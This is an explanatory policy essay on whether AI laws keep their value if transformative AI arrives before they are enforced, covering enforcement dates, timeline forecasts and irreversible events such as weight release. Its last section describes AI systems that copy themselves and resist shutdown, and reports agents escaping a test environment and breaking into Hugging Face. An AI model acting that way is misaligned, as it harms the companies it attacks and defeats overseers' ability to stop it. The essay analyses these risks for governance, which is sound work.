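# Whether AI laws keep their value if transformative AI arrives before they are enforced

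## What it would mean for a law to come too late

Governments take years to write laws on artificial intelligence, and more years can pass before anyone pays a fine under them. Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, to arrive within that span. Some people therefore conclude that the laws will be worth nothing when it comes, and that the effort now going into them should go into technical research on making AI systems safe. This is the sceptic's inference. The sceptic doubts the law but takes the technology very seriously, and the inference becomes more persuasive the faster somebody expects AI to improve.

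According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations notes in *The closing window for AI governance*. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with an older problem, the Collingridge dilemma of 1980. Governments can intervene early in a technology's life, before they know what its effects will be, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

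Neither the pacing problem nor the Collingridge dilemma fully supports the sceptic's position. The pacing problem is a lag that a parliament can close, even if it regulates a technology ten years late. Under the Collingridge dilemma, late action is harder but can still achieve something. The sceptic claims that there is a deadline after which catching up no longer helps. Whether such a deadline exists depends on what it means for transformative AI to arrive and for a law to be in time.

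### What counts as arrival

The term "transformative AI" owes much of its currency to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Writing for it, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Under the more detailed one, AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

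- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a very advanced surveillance technology or autonomous weapon might be.

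Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for a law because the rough definition concerns effects, while most of the detailed one concerns abilities. A system that could do most paid work would satisfy the detailed definition on the day its developer finished it, even if no employer had bought it yet.

To show how large a change Open Philanthropy had in mind, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the transition that followed the industrial revolution dwarfs the Black Death and both world wars. Open Philanthropy's forecast required only that something had more or less locked in the change by the forecast date, even if the change itself came later, which makes the arrival of transformative AI harder to date.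 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) finds it far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Two people who agree that transformative AI will arrive in a given year may have different events in mind. One may mean the first capable model, which a developer could finish and keep to itself. Another may mean automated AI research, when AI systems do the work of the people who build them. Either event is a capability threshold, a level of ability that people take to mark the arrival of transformative AI. An economist is more likely to mean wide use, when firms and governments have reorganised around the technology and the change is visible in statistics. Definitions of related terms differ in the same way. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can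 do, notes that some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rest on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. Some people reserve the term for superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every domain.

These events might come within months of each other or decades apart. Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, assumes a substantial period between the widespread, disruptive deployment of AGI and the development of superintelligence. He grants that his argument will not suit readers who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that this period almost disappears. Much of the dispute over late laws depends on how long people expect the gap to be, because sceptics who expect everything to happen at once see no time for a law to work after arrival, while those who expect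 a slow spread see plenty.

### The stages of a law

"Before the law" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a parliament passes an act at the start of year 1 that requires developers to test every large model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it. Companies get a year to prepare, so the duty applies from the start of year 2, the application date. The regulator needs time to hire staff, so the act lets it demand documents and impose fines only from the start of year 3, the enforcement date. It opens a case against a company, the company contests it, and the first penalty comes in year 5.

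Now suppose a company finishes a model able to do most of its own researchers' work in the middle of year 2, and such models come into wide economic use at the start of year 8. Whether the same law comes too late depends on which event counts as arrival. If arrival means the capable model, enforcement starts six months too late, although the duty already binds the company. If arrival means wide use, the regulator will have had its powers for five years.

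The fairest date for judging whether a law came too late is the date it becomes enforceable, because an authority that can investigate and punish has the powers it needs, even if it has not yet fined anyone. Counting from the first penalty makes almost any law seem later than it is, while counting from passage makes it seem earlier, since a law that nobody has to obey yet may change very little. The date when people must obey a law and the date when it can be enforced are sometimes the same and sometimes a year or more apart.

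### The premises the inference needs

Grant the sceptic the calendar, then, and assume that transformative AI does arrive before the enforcement date. It still does not follow that the law is worthless. The inference needs three further premises:

1. A law does nothing before an authority can enforce it.
2. Nothing that the law regulates continues after arrival.
3. No law is worth more after arrival than before.

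A law's value is whatever it achieves before transformative AI arrives plus whatever it achieves afterwards. Since arrival precedes enforcement, the premise about enforcement implies that the law achieves nothing before arrival. The premise about continuity rules out later value for laws on conduct that is already common today. Some laws, however, concern things that barely exist today and that arrival would create or greatly enlarge, and the sceptic needs the last premise to rule out later value for those. If any of the three premises fails for a particular law, that law keeps some value.

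The premise about enforcement rests on the assumption that companies respond only to penalties. Those who reject it point to anticipatory compliance, in which a company changes its conduct because of a law that does not yet bind it or that no authority can yet enforce. A developer that must have a testing programme on the application date has to build it earlier, and the tests it runs in the meantime are real tests. This shows only that *B* can be positive before the regulator is able to enforce the law. How often companies change their conduct early, and how much of that change the law causes, are empirical questions.

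Whether a rule still has anything to govern after transformative AI arrives depends on what it regulates. A rule on making governs whether and how a developer may train a system. A rule on releasing sets the conditions a developer must meet before giving outsiders access to the system. A rule on using governs what anyone, from a hospital to a police force, may do with an existing system. Steven Koonin (2026) complains in *Regulating AI Development* that much of the current debate obscures a similar distinction. He regards rules on the domestic use of AI as feasible and already under way, and rules on the development of ever more capable systems as far harder.

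Rules on making, releasing and using AI become too late at different times. Once a company has trained the first capable model, a rule on making can no longer prevent that model, though the company and its rivals will presumably train others. A rule on releasing may still be in time. If the company keeps the model and uses it for its own research, a form of internal deployment, a rule on releasing does not cover that work, but a rule on using might. Most of the use that lawmakers worry about, in hiring, medicine, policing or war, has yet to happen at that point. This leaves room for the view that law matters most during diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after it exists. Leicht fits this view because he expects political institutions to be most receptive to drastic measures once AI is already disrupting the economy. So does *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary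 from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, in which the failure to stop AI leaves governance with the different task of controlling the most dangerous uses.

The sceptic's best support on continuity comes from people who think that some events irreversibly prevent a legal measure from achieving its aim, whatever lawmakers later enact. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) analyses how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development at all, but his advice is almost the opposite of the sceptic's. He wants governments to act soon, while the measures that would keep restraint possible are still fairly easy to take, because it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come. The belief that a law can come too late is a reason to give up on it only if one also believes that nobody can make it take effect sooner.

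Two groups think some laws become more valuable when transformative AI arrives. Advocates of wealth-sharing laws argue that profits may be modest now and enormous later. A tax or public stake that yields little in an ordinary year could then become the main way most people benefit from automated labour. The other group wants governments to prepare powers and institutions now and leave detailed rules for later. A power to inspect laboratories, for example, may go unused for years and then be needed within a week. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree with the sceptic that building the capacity to govern transformative AI takes years, and conclude that governments must therefore begin before the capabilities appear.

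*A* could also be zero whatever the law is about, because the state might be unable to make a powerful developer obey, even if model use continued and profits soared. A sceptic who argues this is making a claim about governments, and it applies to a tax as much as to a safety test. It also has little to do with timing, since a state that weak would be no more able to enforce a law it had passed ten years earlier.

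### The weaker claim

If the sceptic's inference is meant to cover every law, one law that keeps its value is enough to refute it. A sensible sceptic will therefore claim only that late laws lose most of their value. This is a much better position, and people who work on AI policy hold versions of it. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Miles Brundage recalls that in late 2024 he called for comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025 at the latest. The country missed that date by a wide margin, and he thinks a great deal was lost through the delay. With an earlier start, he suggests, there might soon have been enough qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies across many risks. Now he would settle for checking the top few dozen, perhaps fewer, for a narrow set of risks. The most he hopes for is to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower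 world would have allowed, and he is not sure that even this is possible. He still wants more people to work on policy.

That combination is coherent, because how much value a law loses by being late does not settle where the next hour of effort should go. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research group Forethought separates two quantities that bear on this decision: how probable each scenario for the arrival of AGI is, and how much good a given strategy would do in that scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 units if its enforcement date comes well before AGI arrives, and that there is a 60% chance AGI arrives first. On the sceptic's original claim, the law is worth nothing if AGI arrives first, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. On the weaker claim, it might keep a tenth of its value in that case, which adds only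 6 units. Under both claims, 40 units come from the 40% of cases in which the sceptic has the dates wrong, so even someone who accepts the whole inference has reason to work on the law unless they are very sure that AGI will arrive first.

Technical research, the alternative to legislation, has a deadline too. A safety method that researchers complete after developers have deployed the dangerous system is late, much as a statute would be. If transformative AI is close, a year of research may well achieve more than a year of legislative work. But the sceptic has to show that by comparing the two over the same years, and the result may differ between a ban on training and a tax.

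## When AI laws take effect and when transformative AI is forecast

The sceptic's argument starts from the claim that transformative AI will arrive before any authority can enforce the laws that governments have passed. Legislators have now set most of the enforcement dates, so the claim can be checked law by law. The table shows how the main laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Application date | Enforcement date | Position in December 2026 |
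|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Enforceable |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Registration open |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
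| Illinois SB 315, audits | 2028 | 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

All three state laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry. New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the National Law Review reports. These states can punish breaches as soon as the duties begin, whereas in Europe the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

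Europe's high-risk duties start so late because the EU postponed them. They cover AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI inside products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for sensitive uses by sixteen months and those for products by a year. The hiring rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. Because legislators chose this delay, the late start dates don't prove that law is too slow for AI.

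### Whether Congress will override the state laws

The American dates also depend on Congress, which can override state AI laws with a federal law but has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for national legislation. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state ones.

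None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state can still weaken its law before a court decides. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, and in May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version that relies on notices to the public.

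The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier draft from the same legislators would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A three-year bar that began in mid-2027 would last until mid-2030, well past the earliest dates forecast for transformative AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

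On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the clause a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may still move faster than Congress. For now, the state dates in the table still apply.

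### The evidence for arrival in 2027

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, mainly because of an investigation by METR. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They had access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team believed that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

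The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

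METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, but they saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

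Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and METR itself considers that reliance far from ideal for questions this important.

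Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that closely resembles METR's finding. Under the policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of its stock market debut, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

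Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger gain in each researcher's productivity. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments stays fixed, the rate of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the company needs between four and nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times the labour. If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

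That calculation depends on how much extra computing power the researchers had for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if R&D compute also doubles. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't change how fast Anthropic is progressing, but a speed-up that depends on buying ever more compute may be harder to sustain than one that AI produces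 by itself.

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

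Their methods give a range of dates for that researcher:

- The group's full model, when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, has a median of February 2027.
- A simpler projection of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
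- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

Several methods point to roughly the same period, but they all rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may look. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecast, and if the redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes, the revised dates lose much of their support. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026, and they have not settled why it was wrong. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and do not draw the sceptic's conclusion from any of this.

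If AI could do an AI researcher's work in 2027, superintelligence would not necessarily follow soon afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards shorter timelines for fully automating AI research, because AI is already better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, which requires AI's improvement of AI to keep accelerating even when the supply of compute stays fixed.

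Davidson divides that feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain, because a shortage of compute for experiments might hold back even a very large supply of AI labour. Anthropic's doubling is evidence against economists who expected such a shortage to slow progress immediately, but it could still do so later. He has changed his view of the third stage only a little. He considers the question open and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

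If the feedback loop is weak, a law that arrives six months late would have more time to make a difference. But Davidson thinks automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, so he still does not expect ample time.

### The evidence for a later date

The fast forecasts rely heavily on benchmarks, which tend to use tasks with answers that a computer can check. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI's performance in their own research work. He uses the task horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks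 and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizons by more than 100 times.

OpenAI gives a more encouraging account of the same work. In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, the company estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, and OpenAI still describes humans as central. The two accounts are compatible because Naam sets a stricter standard. His standard suits the question of whether AI could replace researchers, since a company without them would need reliable systems, but it is less suited to judging how much AI speeds researchers up, because they can discard a failed attempt and try again.

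The 33-fold gap would not by itself put transformative AI far off, because it is only about five doublings. If OpenAI's real-world horizon doubled every four months, as METR's benchmark horizon has, it would reach the present benchmark estimate in about 20 months. Naam's case for a long delay therefore depends on his other claim, that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark one. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But this evidence covers only five months at one company, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. He blames Anthropic for releasing so little.

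METR has found a similar weakness in the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness is a better reason to doubt that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 than a low score on routine coding would be.

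The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reports a much later date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

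This definition partly explains the gap between 2027 and 2050 for the superhuman AI researcher, since a system could excel at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. But the AI Futures Project's standard for automating white-collar work is at least as demanding, because it requires AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The two groups therefore disagree by decades about roughly the same event. The institute's experts answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and some would presumably give earlier dates now, but the median would have to move a lot to come anywhere near 2028.

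### Which laws would be late

The earliest event that might count as the arrival of transformative AI is the doubling of progress at Anthropic. If Cotra is right that the company crossed its threshold by October 2026, California's law and the EU's powers over general-purpose models were enforceable in time, but the New York and Illinois laws were about two months late. A doubling at one company falls far short of a second industrial revolution, so measuring against this date makes the laws look later than they are.

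A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a better test. New York's law and the main duties in Illinois become enforceable before even the February 2027 estimate, but only by weeks, which would leave little time to investigate a company. If the researcher arrives in the autumn, regulators will have had most of a year. The Illinois audits and the EU's rules on high-risk uses, which start in December 2027, would come after the researcher arrives under most of the AI Futures Project's forecasting methods. The EU's rules on high-risk products would come after it under all of them.

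The same forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On their view, it is at least that likely to arrive before the Illinois audits and the EU's product rules start. The chance that it arrives before the rules on high-risk uses is only slightly lower, since those rules start four weeks before the end of 2027. If such AI arrived a year later, at the end of 2028, every law in the table would already be enforceable. If it arrived in 2050, even the last of them would have been in force for more than twenty years.

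The sceptic's premise that transformative AI will arrive before the laws take effect therefore holds for the EU's high-risk duties and the Illinois audits, but only if the fast forecasts are right. Most of these late laws govern how AI is used, so they would still apply to its use after it arrives. The Illinois audits are a harder case because they check developers, and an audit in 2028 cannot affect how a company built a system in 2027.

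## The case that some events make the rules pointless

An auditor who arrives a year late can still examine the next model, but the sceptic is worried about an event that no later law could reverse. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *The Closing Window* to persuade governments to act, but the paper also contains the best argument that some laws can come too late to matter.

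### The restraint that governments could lose

Barnett begins with a hypothetical in which the major powers decide that further AI development is too risky and agree to restrain it. They prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model. They move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres they can monitor, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. They also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on training capable models with less computation. Each country applies the rules at home and lets its rivals check that it does. People could keep using today's AI systems, which Barnett does not consider dangerous enough to restrict.

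These rules are supposed to prevent anyone from training what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. The term includes any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, but also any that could substantially help to develop such a model, or that somebody could modify to do either.

Barnett describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, in four groups: failures of hardware governance, erosion of the training threshold, dangerous models, and loss of political feasibility. He also rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse. The table gives the ratings most relevant to whether a law can come too late.

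| Pathway | Group | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases such a model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Algorithms keep improving | Threshold erosion | Almost impossible |
| Research restrictions fail | Threshold erosion | Difficult |
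| Governments lose track of existing chips | Hardware governance | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Political feasibility | Difficult |
| Developers or states evade chip monitoring | Hardware governance | Reversible |
| States refuse international verification | Political feasibility | Reversible |

Of the fifteen pathways, Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Only the development of dangerous models gets the worst rating throughout. He thinks eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly lead someone to develop such a model. Losing track of chips, for instance, matters largely because someone could use the missing ones to train a dangerous model. The case for a legal end point therefore depends mostly on what changes once such a model exists.

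### Why a finished model is harder to control than a training run

During training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Few organisations have that many, and satellites can find the large data centres that hold them, so an authority that wants to prevent a training run knows where to send inspectors. The Centre for Future Generations points out, however, that nobody can tell from above what the chips are doing.

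Running the finished model may take only a few chips. Suppose one copy needs eight. The chips from a 100,000-chip training run could then run 12,500 copies. An authority could stop the training run by switching off 99% of those chips, but if it did so after training had finished, the remaining 1,000 could still run 125 copies. To control the model's use, the authority would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

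The developer also cannot easily get rid of the model. Developers normally train a frontier model by running many instances on different chips, and they save its weights repeatedly during training, so a finished model already exists in many copies. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

The developer could delete every copy it knows about, but proving to an outsider that no copy remains is still an unsolved problem, according to Barnett. This matters most between rival states. If one of them honestly deletes a dangerous model, the others still have to consider that it might have kept a copy, which gives them a reason to keep or build their own. The developer may also want to keep a copy, and it could do so far more easily than an outside thief could take one.

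A rule on training therefore loses its purpose once a dangerous model exists. Even if every company obeyed a training ban from that day on, anyone with a copy could still use the model. Governments would have to control its use instead. They could try to detect forbidden work, such as weapons development, or verify that chips run only approved models. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. He says authorities should at least start monitoring the developer immediately, but a copy might already be elsewhere.

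The training ban would still prevent other models, so Barnett's argument works only if one dangerous model is enough to make the ban pointless. That is plausible if the model could cause a catastrophe by itself. It is less clear if the model is dangerous only because it could help build another, since an authority could still try to stop the next training run. The mechanism also depends on how developers build AI today, and Barnett accepts that future methods might blur the line between training a model and running it.

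### Public release or theft of dangerous weights

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, all use goes through the developer's servers, and a government can have the model switched off. This happened in June 2026, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it and from the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after adding a safeguard. The government had relied on export controls because no American AI law gave it the power to stop a running system.

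That order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, which its holder can alter and pass on without the developer's knowledge. Theft has the same effect, except that fewer people may have the weights at first. The authorities might then be able to stop the weights from spreading, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

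Public release or theft of a model mainly defeats powers of withdrawal and recall. The most important of these for general-purpose models is in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among the forty laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez surveyed, this was the only binding power to stop a general-purpose model rather than a system or service built on one. It should work well against a company that hosts its model. A company that has released the weights could obey by taking down its download page, but the copies on other people's computers would still work. None of the forty instruments is addressed to the websites that distribute models.

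Pre-deployment rules, the duties a developer must meet before release, also serve no purpose for a model that is already public. A duty to protect weights likewise serves no purpose once they have been stolen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the steps developers take before releasing weights matter all the more because release is irreversible. Developers may not have much time to take those steps, because open models have come close to the best closed ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk.

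After the release, governments could still prosecute people who used the model to commit crimes, and investigators might be able to trace it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for tracing a modified model to its original and for marking weights so that copies remain identifiable after someone changes them. These methods could help a court decide who was responsible or help a website remove copies, but they cannot switch a copy off.

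An open release is irreversible, but it defeats the purpose of safety law only if the model is dangerous enough for one uncontrolled copy to matter. Most open releases are not that dangerous. Open weights also let outsiders audit a model, repeat research on it and adapt it to neglected languages, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes withholding only the most capable systems.

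### An AI system beyond human control

A court order to switch off an AI system is useless if the company can no longer do so. Barnett considers a future AI that could acquire its own computing power, copy itself to new machines and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Some such systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. Shutting down a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult, and Barnett thinks even extreme measures, such as trying to turn off the global internet, might not work.

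Existing rules address this danger mostly in advance. California's SB 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to assessing and reducing the risk. If a system escaped, a report would help only if someone could still act on it, and a fine would not bring the system back.

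Whether loss of control would be final depends on how severe it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For a law, those two possibilities are very different. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, separate them by plotting twelve scenarios according to how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. They arrive at three degrees:

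- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

Law would lose its usefulness only in a strict loss of control, which would end everything else too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how to detect loss of control from public information, also treats it as a matter of degree. In a bounded case, governments would need legal powers more than ever to cut off computing services, make companies share what they knew and coordinate with one another. The legal scholar Jon Truby wants a UN-backed emergency plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single channel for communication, according to the NUS Centre for International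 Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

Perez gives a practical reason why such powers could work. A model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into action using accounts, passwords and network connections. Someone can therefore stop the system by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This works only while people control that access, and Barnett worries about systems that could obtain computing power for themselves.

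The only serious test so far came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another got out of their test environment. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this was probably a deviation, because people contained it within days. The incident shows in practice that agents can escape a real company's controls, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could keep evading people who were trying to stop it.

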